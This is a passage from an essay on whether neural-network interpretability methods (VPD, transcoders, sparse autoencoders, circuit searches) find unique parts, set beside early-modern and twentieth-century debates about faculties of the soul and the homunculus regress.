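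There are too many combinations to test them all, so VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask value between its importance, g, and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can take any value from fully off to fully on. Some masks are chosen at random. Others are adversarial, meaning that an optimisation procedure searches within these limits for the values that change the output most. Training then adjusts the decomposition to reduce that change.

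For example, after the prompt "The princess lost", the network gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers first searched for the subcomponents responsible by switching all the others fully off, and found that six were enough. These formed two neat pathways. One carried the information that a princess is female, and the other responded to the verb by making a pronoun more likely. With only these six active, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

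A circuit that outperforms the network it came from ought to arouse suspicion. Adversarial masks on the remaining subcomponents reduced the word's probability to below 0.0005. The circuit's six subcomponents could produce the word, but other active parts of the network raised the probability of different words, and the circuit left out whatever normally counteracts those parts. A search that included adversarial masks kept 150 subcomponents, but adversarial masks still lowered the probability to 0.443.

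Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem wherever researchers look for subnetworks by masking alone. That would include the learned masks of Csordás and colleagues, although they also checked what the network lost when they removed the weights each mask kept.

### A test on a small language model

The network in this example has four layers and 67 million parameters. The researchers decomposed its 24 weight matrices, not counting the ones that convert tokens into vectors and back. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, about 10,000 ended up in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each token.

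The network's prediction loss was 2.71. It was 2.72 with every subcomponent on, and between 2.94 and 3.02 with only the important ones on, depending on the cut-off. The important subcomponents alone therefore predict about as well as the network did after 8% to 12% of its training.

The decomposition also only partly met the third requirement. The KL divergence between its outputs and the network's was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 25 after 160 steps. The researchers don't think complete robustness is desirable, because a strong enough search can exploit slight interference from parts that are effectively inactive. They say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

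The most interesting results concern attention. For each token, a head computes a query, and it gives more weight to earlier tokens whose keys match that query. Researchers usually treat the head as the unit, as with the Name Movers in GPT-2 small. VPD splits the query and key matrices for all the heads in a layer together. Apart from an adjustment for distance, the match in head h is then a sum over pairs of subcomponents:

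score_h = Σ (v_q · x)(u_q^h · u_k^h)(v_k · x′),

where x is the current token's vector, x′ is the earlier token's, and q and k run over the query and key subcomponents. The read directions are the same for every head. Only the write directions differ.

Bushnaq and colleagues found a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent that together made several heads in the network's second layer attend to the previous token. One of these heads gives most of its weight to that token, and an analyst would normally label it a "previous-token head" without looking further. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect. The unit responsible is therefore spread over several heads, each of which also does other things. Other functions were more concentrated.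 For example, a detector for phrases such as "it is" and "there is" lay mostly in one head, with a smaller share in another.

### Comparison with transcoders, and an edit by hand

When the researchers replaced all four MLP blocks with a decomposition, VPD raised the loss by less than transcoders with a similar number of active parts did. But the comparison gave VPD an advantage, because its training rewards correct final outputs, while ordinary transcoders learn to match the activations at each layer. When the researchers also trained the transcoders on final outputs, VPD no longer did better. One set of per-layer transcoders, with 16 active features each, raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

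Those transcoders, however, did badly on inputs unlike the ones they were trained on. Each was trained on inputs from the original network. When the researchers chained them together, so that each received the imperfect output of the ones before, the loss rose by about 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained in a chain did badly when they received inputs from the original network instead. The researchers conclude that these had learned to correct for each other's errors as well as to imitate the MLPs. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under every arrangement. This is good evidence that its parts are closer to what the network does, even though they aren't the most accurate substitute.

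VPD's parts were about as easy to interpret as those of ordinary transcoders once the researchers had discarded low importance values. In the test, a language model was given several texts that activated the same part and one that did not, and had to pick the odd one out.

VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary breaks a broad feature into narrow ones. With half to four times the usual number of subcomponents available, VPD always used between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used nearly all of their features. In a second comparison, 57.0% of features in a small per-layer transcoder had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% of VPD subcomponents. This result is less convincing because separate runs of VPD don't match each other well, so the low figure may reflect subcomponents with no close match at all rather than an absence of splitting.

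Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the network by hand. They found a subcomponent in the third layer that was active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and had little or no activity elsewhere. They pointed its write direction at the letter "o" to make the network turn every emoticon into a surprised face. This worked, which supports their interpretation of the subcomponent. However, fine-tuning the same matrix with a small trained add-on (a LoRA) on 947 examples gave a better balance between success and side effects. Fine-tuning on only ten examples still beat the hand edit on the surrounding text, though not on text in general. The researchers call their example cherry-picked because they chose a task that seemed to have a few subcomponents dedicated to it.

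### One matrix, two divisions

Meeting the first requirement does little to settle what the parts are. The 2 by 2 identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged, is a sum of two rank-one matrices along the axes (semicolons separate the rows):

[1 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1].

It is equally a sum of two along the diagonals:

[1 0; 0 1] = [½ ½; ½ ½] + [½ −½; −½ ½].

Given the vector (3, 1), the axis pieces output (3, 0) and (0, 1), while the diagonal pieces output (2, 2) and (1, −1). Both pairs add up to (3, 1). Rotating the directions by any other angle gives another valid pair.

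We can't work out which pair is right from the matrix alone, but we might be able to if we also look at the inputs. If every input lies on an axis, like (3, 0) or (0, 2), only one axis piece is needed for each input, and the other outputs zero. The same input would need both diagonal pieces, since (3, 0) is (1.5, 1.5) plus (1.5, −1.5), so minimality selects the axis pieces. If every input lies on a diagonal, minimality selects the diagonal pieces, and if inputs point in all directions, it doesn't clearly favour either pair.

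Later layers can also settle the choice of axes. If they use only the sum of the two coordinates, the diagonal piece that outputs (2, 2) is enough for every input, because the other piece's coordinates always sum to zero. VPD can use this because it judges importance by the final output. But if the analyst chose different text, VPD could find different parts in the same weights. Saha and colleagues faced a similar choice when they looked for separable subspaces, and settled it by naming two functions in advance.

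### Many circuits for one behaviour

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival explanations of networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. You can build XOR from simpler logic gates in several ways. For example, "A or B, but not both" has different intermediate steps from "A without B, or B without A". The researchers wanted to know which steps the network used, and where.

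They ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they listed every interpretation of its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the activations. Each circuit had 535.8 interpretations on average, or about 45,500 in total across all the circuits.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. They required that changing a step in the algorithm always have the same effect as changing the matching neurons. Both algorithms met this requirement, with 159 perfect matches in total.

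The count of 85 overstates the problem, because a circuit with a superfluous neuron counts separately from the same circuit without it. Also, a circuit that works alone has only been shown to be sufficient, like the six subcomponents that predicted "her". The algorithm search is stronger evidence of the problem, because it tests interventions on the network's internal states and two different algorithms still passed.

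When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers of their networks from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because it left less spare capacity. The same effect might reduce the number of explanations for language models, which learn a great many tasks, but the decline was no longer statistically significant beyond four gates.

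The researchers also trained a somewhat larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. They accept that language models may be different, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should show why.

### Features that depend on the dictionary

Leask and colleagues asked whether sparse autoencoders find a canonical set of features, which they define as one that is unique, complete and atomic (its members can't be divided further). They trained eight autoencoders, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2 small, and also used two that other researchers had trained on a larger model.

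To test completeness, they inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some features made the copy of the activations worse, because the smaller dictionary already covered the same information. Others improved it, so the smaller dictionary must have been missing something. This happened at each of the four steps they examined in detail, from 768 features up to 12,288. These results don't prove that the largest dictionary is incomplete, but they give no sign of a size at which the gaps close.

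"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether features are atomic by training one sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of another. The new autoencoder often split a feature into others that made sense. For example, a feature for "Einstein" was roughly a sum of features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

The sparsity penalty helps to explain why dictionaries of different sizes contain different features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and each shape, can describe a blue square with two active features. A larger dictionary can have a feature for each of the nine combinations, so a blue square needs only one. The penalty favours the larger dictionary because fewer features are active, but its features no longer show that a blue square and a blue circle share a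 colour.

Writing the Einstein direction as a sum of others describes its geometry, but doesn't show that the network builds its Einstein feature from them. One test would be to remove "Germany" from the activations. If this changed what the model did with Einstein in the expected way, it would be evidence that the decomposition describes the model as well as the dictionary.

Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They suggest trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

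### Agreement between runs

Another check is to run a method again with a different random seed, the number that fixes its random starting point. If there is one correct set of parts and the method finds it, the runs should agree. Bushnaq and colleagues took each part from one run, found the most similar part in another, and averaged the similarities. An average of 1 means every part has an exact counterpart.

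| Parts compared between runs | Average best match |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder, trained to match activations | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained to match activations | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on final outputs | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on final outputs | 0.35 |
| VPD, read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
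| VPD before training, whole subcomponents | 0.01 |

VPD does far better than chance and slightly better than transcoders trained on final outputs, but much worse than transcoders trained in the usual way. The score for whole subcomponents is especially low because both directions have to match. The similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their directions, so two similarities of 0.5 give only 0.25.

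High agreement between runs doesn't show that a method has found the right parts. The singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into rank-one pieces at right angles, gives the same pieces every time unless some of them are equally strong, as in the identity matrix, but nobody takes that as evidence that the pieces are a network's mechanisms. Transcoders trained to match activations may agree because every run has the same detailed target, including activity that has little effect on the output.

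Low agreement is more informative. If two runs satisfy the requirements about equally well but return different parts, the requirements don't single out one set. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly suspect there may be a whole space of equally good decompositions, all mechanistically faithful, and they prioritize faithfulness over agreement. That priority is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with talk of "ground truth" mechanisms.

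### What narrows the choice

One reply to non-uniqueness is to require a good decomposition to do more than reproduce the output. The usual extra condition is sparsity, which could select one pair of pieces in the identity example but can also select the wrong pieces, as with the blue square. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity didn't single out one explanation in their networks, and they ask why anyone should reject a completely different explanation because it uses one more neuron.

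A related idea is to prefer the decomposition with the shortest description. Bushnaq and colleagues use this to decide which subcomponents belong together, by minimising

cost = Σ s_i (log₂ k + α r_i),

where k is the number of groups, s_i is how often group i matters, and r_i is how many subcomponents it contains. Picking out one of k groups takes log₂ k bits, and α is the price of having to examine each subcomponent in it.

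Suppose there are 1,024 groups, so that picking one takes 10 bits. Two subcomponents matter at 100 tokens each, and at 50 of those tokens they matter together. Kept separate, they take 200 × (10 + α) bits. Merged, they matter at 150 tokens and take 150 × (10 + 2α) bits, ignoring the tiny change in the number of groups. Merging takes fewer bits when α = 4 (2,700 against 2,800) but more when α = 6 (3,300 against 3,200). The rule's answer therefore depends on the analyst's choice of α, which the researchers say they didn't tune carefully. They also say that the field lacks a principled measure of how simple a component's computation is.

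Requiring robustness to ablation narrows the choice most. It rules out the lookup table and the six-part circuit for "her", and would probably rule out many of the 85 XOR circuits, though Méloux and colleagues didn't apply this test. But it can't distinguish between interchangeable copies. Suppose two components each supply 1, and a later neuron is active if the total is at least 1. An analyst can label the first important and the second unimportant, and every permitted ablation of the second will leave the output unchanged. The opposite labelling also passes the test. Networks with backup heads may well contain cases like this.

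Another reply is that several decompositions can be true together. A dictionary with "blue" and "square" doesn't contradict one with "blue square", because they describe the same activations at different levels of detail. This accounts for many of the differences between dictionary sizes, but not for the XOR results, where Méloux and colleagues kept the behaviour and the type of explanation fixed and still found incompatible algorithms.

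When explanations conflict, a finer intervention might distinguish between them. If none could, the explanations might be like the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of classical mechanics. Méloux and colleagues mention these as theories that posit different entities but make identical predictions. They also describe a pragmatic position, on which an explanation needs only to predict and control the network. By that standard, an engineer who wants to delete an ability can use any decomposition that correctly predicts what the deletion will do. An auditor who searches a list of features for a dangerous ability is in a weaker position, because a dictionary that is too small may omit an ability the network has.

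### Designed modules and later decompositions

The experts in a mixture of experts raise fewer of these problems because the program defines them as separate. Retraining the model with a different random seed may change what each expert does, but not the boundaries between experts. By contrast, splitting a matrix into rank-one pieces doesn't change how the network runs, and the pieces are separate only when an experimenter intervenes on them.

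| | Modules built into the design | Decomposition made after training |
|---|---|---|
| Who draws the boundary? | The designers, before training | The analyst, through the choice of method, settings and data |
| Does it constrain execution? | Yes: the network doesn't run an expert that the router leaves out | No: the network computes the same thing however the analyst divides it |
| Is it unique? | The boundaries are, since the code fixes them; the description of each module's job may not be | Often not: other methods, dictionary sizes or seeds can give different parts |
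| What would refute it? | For the boundary, code that shows a different structure; for the job, an ablation that spares it or damages many others | An ablation of supposedly unimportant parts that changes the output, or inputs on which the chosen parts no longer reproduce the network's behaviour |

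## Early-modern objections to inner agents

For most of its history, the idea that a whole can contain parts with goals of their own was applied to the human soul. Plato gave the best-known argument for it. In the seventeenth century, several philosophers objected that people who talked about parts of the soul had turned abilities into little persons, though most of these critics accepted that the soul has those abilities.

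### The argument from conflict

In Book IV of the *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, Plato has Socrates state the principle that one thing cannot do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same object. If it seems to, it is really more than one thing.

Socrates first deals with some apparent exceptions. If a man stands still and waves his arms, one part of him is at rest and another is moving. A top spinning on one spot is at rest with respect to its axis and moving with respect to its circumference. An archer pushes the bow away with one hand and draws the string with the other.

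He then turns to a thirsty man who refuses to drink. The argument has three steps:

1. One thing can't both pursue and refuse the same object at the same time and in the same respect.
2. Some thirsty people both want a drink and refuse it.
3. So something in them pursues the drink, and something else refuses it.

Plato calls the first part appetite and the second reason. He adds a third, spirit, which is the source of anger and pride. His example is Leontius, who wanted to look at some executed corpses, was disgusted with himself, and finally ran up to them cursing his own eyes. Leontius was angry at his appetite, so Plato concludes that spirit and appetite are different parts. He also distinguishes spirit from reason, because small children have plenty of spirit before they can reason.

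Plato treats the parts of the soul as more than abilities, modeling them on the three classes of a city. In his account, each part has its own desires and pleasures. Reason ought to rule with spirit as its ally, but appetite may try to take over.

The argument has two weak points. First, being pulled in opposite directions is different from moving in opposite directions. A sledge can't slide north and south at once, but two people can pull it both ways, and it is still one sledge. If thirst and reluctance are more like pulls than movements, one soul could have both. Second, the pulls would need different sources, but those sources need not be agents. One could be a dry throat and the other a belief that the water is foul.

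Second, the argument sets no limit on the number of parts. Someone who is both hungry and tired may want both to get up and to stay in bed. By the same reasoning, appetite would have to divide into a hungry part and a tired part.

Medieval scholastic philosophers usually spoke of the faculties, or powers, of a single soul. Thomas Aquinas distinguished them by what they do and what they deal with, as sight deals with colour and hearing with sound. In his account, the intellect grasps what is true, and the will is an appetite for what the intellect presents as good. A lower appetite, tied to the senses, has a "concupiscible" branch that pursues pleasant things and an "irascible" branch that responds to obstacles. Aquinas also wrote that the intellect moves the will by showing it a goal, and the will moves the intellect by setting it to work.

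Aquinas didn't mean this as a literal exchange between two agents, though it sounds like one. He wrote that, strictly speaking, a person knows by means of the senses and the intellect, and neither of them knows anything itself. So when later critics objected to the scholastic habit of describing faculties as if they act, they were partly repeating a point that a scholastic had already made.

### Conflict without a second agent

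In *Passions of the soul* (1649), Descartes denies that the soul has parts. He argues that nobody can conceive of half a soul, and that a person who loses a limb doesn't lose a piece of their soul. He therefore has to explain inner conflict without dividing the soul into opposing parts.

Descartes's explanation relies on a small gland in the middle of the brain. He thought that the soul moves the body by moving this gland, and that "animal spirits", a fine matter he believed flowed through the brain and nerves, could move it too. When a thirsty man refuses a drink, the spirits push the gland one way, causing a desire for the drink, and the soul's decision to abstain pushes it the other way. The stronger push cancels the weaker. There are two sources of motion, as Plato's argument requires, but one of them is only moving matter. Descartes thought people believed in a lower part of the soul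 because they had credited the soul with something the body does.

He also explains why the conflict feels like a struggle between two powers. A frightened man can't stop being afraid by deciding to. He has to think of reasons for courage, such as the glory of winning or the shame of running away. One thought may redirect the spirits for a moment, but if the next does not, they return to their old course before the heart and blood have settled. The soul therefore feels pushed both to want something and not to want it "almost at the very same time". Plato's principle does not rule this out, because it applies only to opposites that are exactly simultaneous.

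Descartes also objects to dividing the lower appetite into two branches. He says earlier writers could only mean by this that the soul has a power to desire and a power to be annoyed. But it also has powers to wonder, love, hope and be anxious, so he sees no reason to trace every passion back to the first two.

The theory works best when a bodily urge opposes a considered decision. It is less convincing when someone is torn between two considered decisions, such as whether to keep a promise to a friend or a promise to a brother, because neither side is obviously the body's. Descartes could say that the person's judgment swings back and forth, much as he says fear and ambition pull a weak will first one way and then the other. But that explanation no longer relies on the opposition between soul and body. *Sigmund Descartes?* (2008) examines a related tension: Descartes insists that the mind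 has no parts, yet he often describes inner conflicts, including his own.

Descartes also keeps one inner agent. The animal spirits are only matter, but the soul still perceives what happens at the pineal gland and pushes back against the spirits there.

Locke's *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* explains inner conflict by the changing strength of one person's desires, rather than by a contest between agents inside him. In the second edition (1694), Locke gave up his earlier view that the will follows the greater good and argued that it usually follows the most pressing "uneasiness", by which he meant any pain or unsatisfied desire. His example is a drunkard who sees that he is losing his health and money, and resolves between drinking sessions to stop. When his usual hour comes round, he misses his companions and his wine, and he goes back to the tavern. He hasn't forgotten the greater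 good, but at that moment being without it doesn't bother him enough to keep him away.

Gottfried Leibniz's *New Essays on Human Understanding*, a reply to Locke not published until 1765, treats a decision as the result of many inclinations, some of them too slight to notice. These inclinations are like the ropes on the sledge, except that there may be hundreds of them. Leibniz's account fits the torn promise-keeper better than Descartes's theory does, because any number of inclinations can oppose one another without dividing into bodily and mental sides.

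These accounts show that Plato's evidence about the thirsty man has other explanations, but they don't prove him wrong. They also show that we can't tell from opposed motives alone whether inner agents hold them.

### Who does the willing?

Another objection concerned grammar rather than conflict. Thomas Hobbes and John Bramhall, the bishop of Derry, argued about free will, first in conversation and then in writing. Vere Chappell's edition, *Hobbes and Bramhall on Liberty and Necessity*, collects the main texts.

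Hobbes and Bramhall agreed on more than their tone suggests. In *The Questions Concerning Liberty, Necessity, and Chance* (in volume 5 of *The English Works of Thomas Hobbes*), Hobbes accepts that people are free to do as they will but denies that they are free to will. He thinks "I can do if I will" makes sense, but calls "I can will if I will" absurd.

Bramhall used the scholastic distinction between acts that the will draws out of itself, such as choosing, and acts that it commands other faculties to perform, such as opening the eyes. Hobbes replied that we might as well call dancing an act drawn out of the ability to dance. He also objected that talk of command treats the faculties as a commonwealth or a family whose members can speak to one another, which he thought was no way to look for the truth. In his view, the man himself wills, and his will on a given occasion is just the last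 desire he has before he acts.

Benedict de Spinoza went further in his *Ethics* (1677). In Proposition 48 of Part II, he argues that the mind has no absolute or free will, because each volition is determined by a cause, which is determined by another cause, and so on without end. In a note he adds that faculties of understanding, desiring and loving are either fictions or general terms that we form from particular cases. The will is related to individual volitions as "stoneness" is to individual stones, so we should not think that the will makes volitions any more than we think that stoneness makes stones.

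In Proposition 49, Spinoza then denies that will and intellect are distinct. His example is the thought that a triangle's angles add up to two right angles. We can't affirm this without an idea of a triangle, and he argues that the idea of a triangle already involves the affirmation. He concludes that having an idea and affirming it are not two acts by two faculties.

The obvious objection to Spinoza is that we can consider a claim without accepting it. He answers that a person who suspends judgment has only noticed that they don't understand the matter well enough. In his example, a child who imagined a winged horse, and had no other idea that ruled it out, would believe the horse was there. This may be true of the child, but it is a psychological claim and needs evidence. A reader can also accept that faculties are abstractions and still think that believing and deciding differ.

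Spinoza denies that the mind has faculties but, unlike Descartes, accepts that it has parts. He holds that the human mind consists of a great many ideas, corresponding to the many parts of the body.

### Whether a power can be free

Locke gives the most careful version of the grammatical objection. "Faculty" is a proper enough word, he says, if it means a power. But he suspects that many people have been misled by it into "a confused Notion of so many distinct Agents in us", as Locke puts it, each with its own province and authority, giving orders and obeying them. The traditional question of whether the will is free is his main example. His argument goes like this:

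1. The will is a power, namely a person's ability to start, stop or hold back an action by a thought.
2. Freedom is also a power. A person is free with respect to an action if they can do it or not do it, whichever they will.
3. Powers belong to agents, or more generally to substances. They don't belong to other powers.
4. So the will can't have freedom. To ask whether it does is to ask whether one power has another.

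Locke argues that the question of whether the will is free has no correct answer, not even "no". He compares it to asking whether someone's sleep is swift or their virtue square. Asking whether freedom is itself free, he adds, is like knowing that riches make people rich and then asking whether the riches are rich. He thinks we should ask instead whether the person is free.

Locke illustrates this with a man who is carried, fast asleep, into a room with someone he longs to see, and locked in. When he wakes, he is glad to stay, but he isn't free to leave. He would be just as willing to stay if the door were open, so what he lacks is the power to leave, not a feature of his willing.

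*Thinking and Willing in Locke's Theory of Human Freedom* (Glauser, 2003) separates two mistakes that Locke attributes to his opponents. The first is to say that a power has a power, as in "the will is free". The second is to say that a power acts, as in "the will directs the understanding". Locke mocks the second by arguing that if the will chooses, then a singing faculty sings, a dancing faculty dances, and we could say that the power of singing obeys the power of speaking.

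The third premise is plausible, and Locke needs it to mean only that abilities can't have powers. They can have other features, since a memory can be good for faces and bad for names, and a talent can fade. Because the premise rules out only powers, the conclusion depends heavily on the second premise, that freedom is a power. Someone who says that the will is free may mean something else, for example that nothing determines our choices in advance. That claim may be false, but it doesn't attribute a power to a power, so Locke would need a different argument against it.

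He knew that his opponents could rephrase the question, and he considered whether a *man* is free to will. Suppose someone suggests to a man who is walking that he should stop. He must now either will to stop or will to go on, Locke says, so he isn't free to avoid willing. Is he at least free to will whichever he pleases? Locke thinks that this asks whether he can will what he wills. Anyone who takes it seriously must suppose that one will determines the acts of another, that a third determines the second, and so on forever. (Twentieth-century philosophers made regresses of this kind into a general argument against inner agents.)

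Glauser points out that in the fifth edition (1706) Locke added a passage accepting a kind of "Liberty in respect of willing", which depends on our ability to suspend a desire and think before we act on it. Glauser argues that this is consistent with Locke's rejection of free will, because his opponents meant something different by free will. Still, the addition shows that dismissing "Is the will free?" as nonsense left a real question about how much control people have over their own choices.

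Locke's own language partly shares the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom* notes that from the second edition on he describes the will as a power to issue commands to one's body or mind. Locke hedges this with "as it were" and warns that words like "ordering" and "choosing" don't express willing exactly. He also says, in a single sentence, that the mind uses these powers and that the man acts. He doesn't say whether the mind is something inside the man, which would leave one inner agent in his account, or only the man himself considered as a thinker, which would avoid the problem.

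### The digestive faculty

Locke also objects that appealing to faculties explains nothing. When people were asked what digested meat in the stomach, he writes, it was "a ready and very satisfactory answer" to say that the digestive faculty did. Likewise, an expulsive faculty expelled things from the body, a motive faculty moved it, the understanding understood, and the will willed. Locke says the first answer means that something able to digest does the digesting, which could hardly be otherwise.

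These answers are flawed because they describe the cause only by its effect. The statement "the digestive faculty digests" is true of any stomach, whether it grinds, cooks or dissolves food. A doctor can't use it to predict what will happen if a patient eats something new, or to decide what to do when digestion fails.

But Locke says he doesn't deny that the body and the mind have faculties, since nothing can do what it has no power to do. He objects to treating the name of a power as an account of how it works. The name can still be a useful place to start. In the 1830s the American army surgeon William Beaumont took gastric juice from a patient whose stomach had an unhealed gunshot wound, put meat in it in a glass vial, and kept it at body temperature. The juice dissolved the meat. Beaumont had found part of what made the stomach able to digest, and he could describe it without mentioning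 digestion, as an acidic liquid that he could collect and that dissolved meat outside the body. Similarly, the faculties that Jerry Fodor brought back into psychology in the twentieth century were supposed to be mechanisms with testable properties.

Leibniz had a similar complaint about bare powers. He thought a faculty that was only a possibility of acting was a fiction, and that anything real must include some tendency to act in one way rather than another. On this point he and Locke differ less than the dialogue form of the *New Essays* suggests.

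### Is the old way of speaking harmless?

Leibniz also answers the charge that faculties are treated as agents. He declines to reopen the long scholastic dispute over whether the faculties are really distinct from the soul and from one another. Even if they were, he says, it would be extravagant to treat them as agents, because substances act through faculties and the faculties themselves don't act. This is a reply to anyone who thinks that Locke has refuted faculties altogether. A man can see by means of his sight, just as he can cut by means of a knife, and both the sight and the knife can be real without being agents.

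Isaac Watts, an English minister who admired Locke and is now better known for his hymns, makes a more practical defence in *Remarks on Mr. Locke's Essay*. He agrees that the understanding and the will are not beings distinct from the soul, and says Locke has proved this ingeniously. He grants that in strict philosophical speech it may be better to say that the man is free. But when ordinary people ask whether the will is free, they are only asking whether the mind is free in what it wills, and Watts notes that Locke himself admits this. He sees no reason to give up a common expression that misleads nobody once a philosopher has briefly explained it.

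Watts also rejects Locke's argument about the man who is walking. He grants that the man may be unable to avoid willing either to keep walking or to stop, but says the question was whether he can determine which one he wills. Watts suspects Locke of obscuring that question.

Locke and Watts nearly agree about using the words for faculties. Locke says that it would be affected to stop using them altogether, and that philosophy should use the ordinary language of the country as far as truth and clarity allow. But he suspects that talk of faculties has caused a lot of confusion, while Watts says that it has no such tendency. Neither offers much evidence beyond his own experience of philosophical disputes.

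The later debate gives Watts some support, because correcting the wording did not resolve the disagreement. Jonathan Edwards, a New England theologian, attacked the doctrine that the will determines itself, which Watts had defended. Edwards agreed with Locke that actions belong to agents and not to their powers, and that careless wording causes mistakes. He then set the point aside, assumed that his opponents meant "the soul willing" when they said "the will", and argued against the doctrine in that form.

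We can test a sentence about faculties by rewriting it with the person as the subject. In his own account of the will, Watts calls the understanding its "director or guide". When the understanding finds two options equally good, the will has no guide, so it chooses by itself and creates its own pleasure in what it has chosen. Although this makes the will and the understanding sound like two people, little is lost in rewriting it about one person. Someone who sees no difference between two options can still pick one, and may come to like it because they picked it. A reader can argue about whether that is true without asking how a will manages without its guide.

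Other sentences are harder to restate as claims about the whole person. Suppose a writer says that a man's understanding hid the danger from his will. If there is only the man, he both knew about the danger and kept it from himself. The sentence may just be a colourful way of saying that he avoided thinking about it. Otherwise, the writer is claiming that one part of the man had information that another part lacked, and has to show that there are two such parts.

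### Parts that have powers of their own

Locke's argument leaves much of the old psychology intact. He still treats perceiving and willing as different powers, and some of his cases show one power without another. A man with palsy may will his legs to move when they can't. Will and desire can also conflict, as when a man is obliged to plead for something but privately hopes his plea will fail. Locke takes this as proof that willing and desiring are different acts.

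He also accepts that acts of one kind can cause acts of another. Singing a certain tune may lead someone to dance a certain dance, and a particular thought may lead to a particular choice. The singing can affect the dancing even though the power of singing does not affect the power of dancing. So it is reasonable to study how a person's thoughts affect their decisions, and even to say, as shorthand, that the understanding guides the will.

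Locke's argument doesn't rule out every inner agent. It shows that if the will is a power, it isn't an agent. But Plato called reason a part of the soul, not a power, and a part might have powers of its own, as a sailor in a ship's crew does. Someone who meant this would avoid the mistake Locke criticized. They would be making a claim about what the soul contains, and Locke would need a different argument against it.

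Descartes could argue that the soul can't contain several agents because it can't be divided. Locke was in a weaker position to use this argument, because he says elsewhere in the *Essay* that, for all we know, God could have given matter the power to think, and matter has parts. Spinoza couldn't use it, because he thought the mind was composite.

Locke's objection rules out one easy way of finding inner agents, which is to infer them from the names of abilities. A sailor is more than whatever pulls the ship's ropes, because we can identify him before we know his job, move him to other work, and find that he has wants of his own, such as supper. Plato's only evidence for a reasoning part was that thirsty people sometimes refuse to drink, and we can learn very little from that about what else such a part could do or want.

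## The regress of inner agents, and replies to it

Explaining an ability by proposing a real part of the mind, with abilities of its own, avoids Locke's objection. But it creates another problem if the part has the same ability it is supposed to explain.

Seeing is the usual example. Light from a tree forms an image at the back of the eye, and it is tempting to add that something further in looks at the image. Philosophers call this inner viewer a homunculus, Latin for "little man". The argument against it goes like this:

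1. A person sees a tree only because an inner viewer sees an image of it.
2. The same explanation holds for all seeing.
3. So the inner viewer sees the image only because another viewer, inside the first, sees an image of that image, and so on without end.

Someone could stop the series by giving up step 2 and saying that the inner viewer sees in some other way. But until they describe that way, they have only moved the question from the person to the viewer. In his *Optics* (1637), Descartes warned readers not to suppose that we perceive images in the brain with another pair of eyes inside it, though he didn't explain how the soul perceives what happens at the pineal gland.

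The argument shows that an image in the head can't explain seeing in general if something always has to see the image. It doesn't rule out images in the head, such as the one on each retina.

### Planning to plan

Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, found the same structure in a common account of intelligent action, which he called the "intellectualist legend". On this account, an act is intelligent only if the person first considers a suitable rule and then carries it out. A chef would have to recite the recipe to himself before he could cook. But people can consider rules intelligently or stupidly. If considering a rule intelligently always required another intelligent act of considering before it, nobody could begin.

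Ryle identifies two places where the regress arises. Suppose a man is about to swim out to a drowning person. He has to recall a relevant maxim rather than a cooking recipe, so on the intellectualist account he must first consider which maxims are relevant, and do that sensibly too. He then has to apply the general maxim to this swimmer in this water. A soldier can accept every strategic principle in Clausewitz and still be a poor general, and giving him another principle about how to apply principles only repeats the problem.

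Ryle also points out that witty people usually can't state the rules by which they make jokes, and that people reasoned correctly before Aristotle wrote down any rules of reasoning. He concludes that an act is intelligent because of the way the person does it. A clown who trips on purpose does one thing skilfully, rather than performing a hidden mental act and then a bodily one.

The regress depends on the assumption that considering a rule always takes intelligence, which a theorist can deny. A pocket calculator follows the rules of addition without first working out which rules are relevant, because pressing a key sets off the right circuit. If some of the steps behind a person's planning work the same way, the regress ends.

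Much of cognitive psychology rests on this possibility. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor was one of its main defenders. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle*, he admitted in 1975 that he was "in trouble" if it was a mistake to give mechanistic answers to the questions Ryle considered conceptual. Fodor replied to Ryle at length, but the encyclopedia also cites Julia Tanney's argument that his replies fail.

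### Can a brain decide?

Anthony Kenny's "The Homunculus Fallacy" (1971) makes an objection about meaning. It starts from Wittgenstein's remark that we can say "it sees" or "it is blind" only of a living human being or something that behaves like one. Kenny argues that psychologists invite confusion when they apply such words to a brain.

The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker developed this into a book, *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003). They call the mistake the "mereological fallacy", after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006), they compare it to saying that an aeroplane's engines fly. The engines help make flight possible, but only the aeroplane flies. Similarly, they say, it is a woman who thinks and decides, not her brain.

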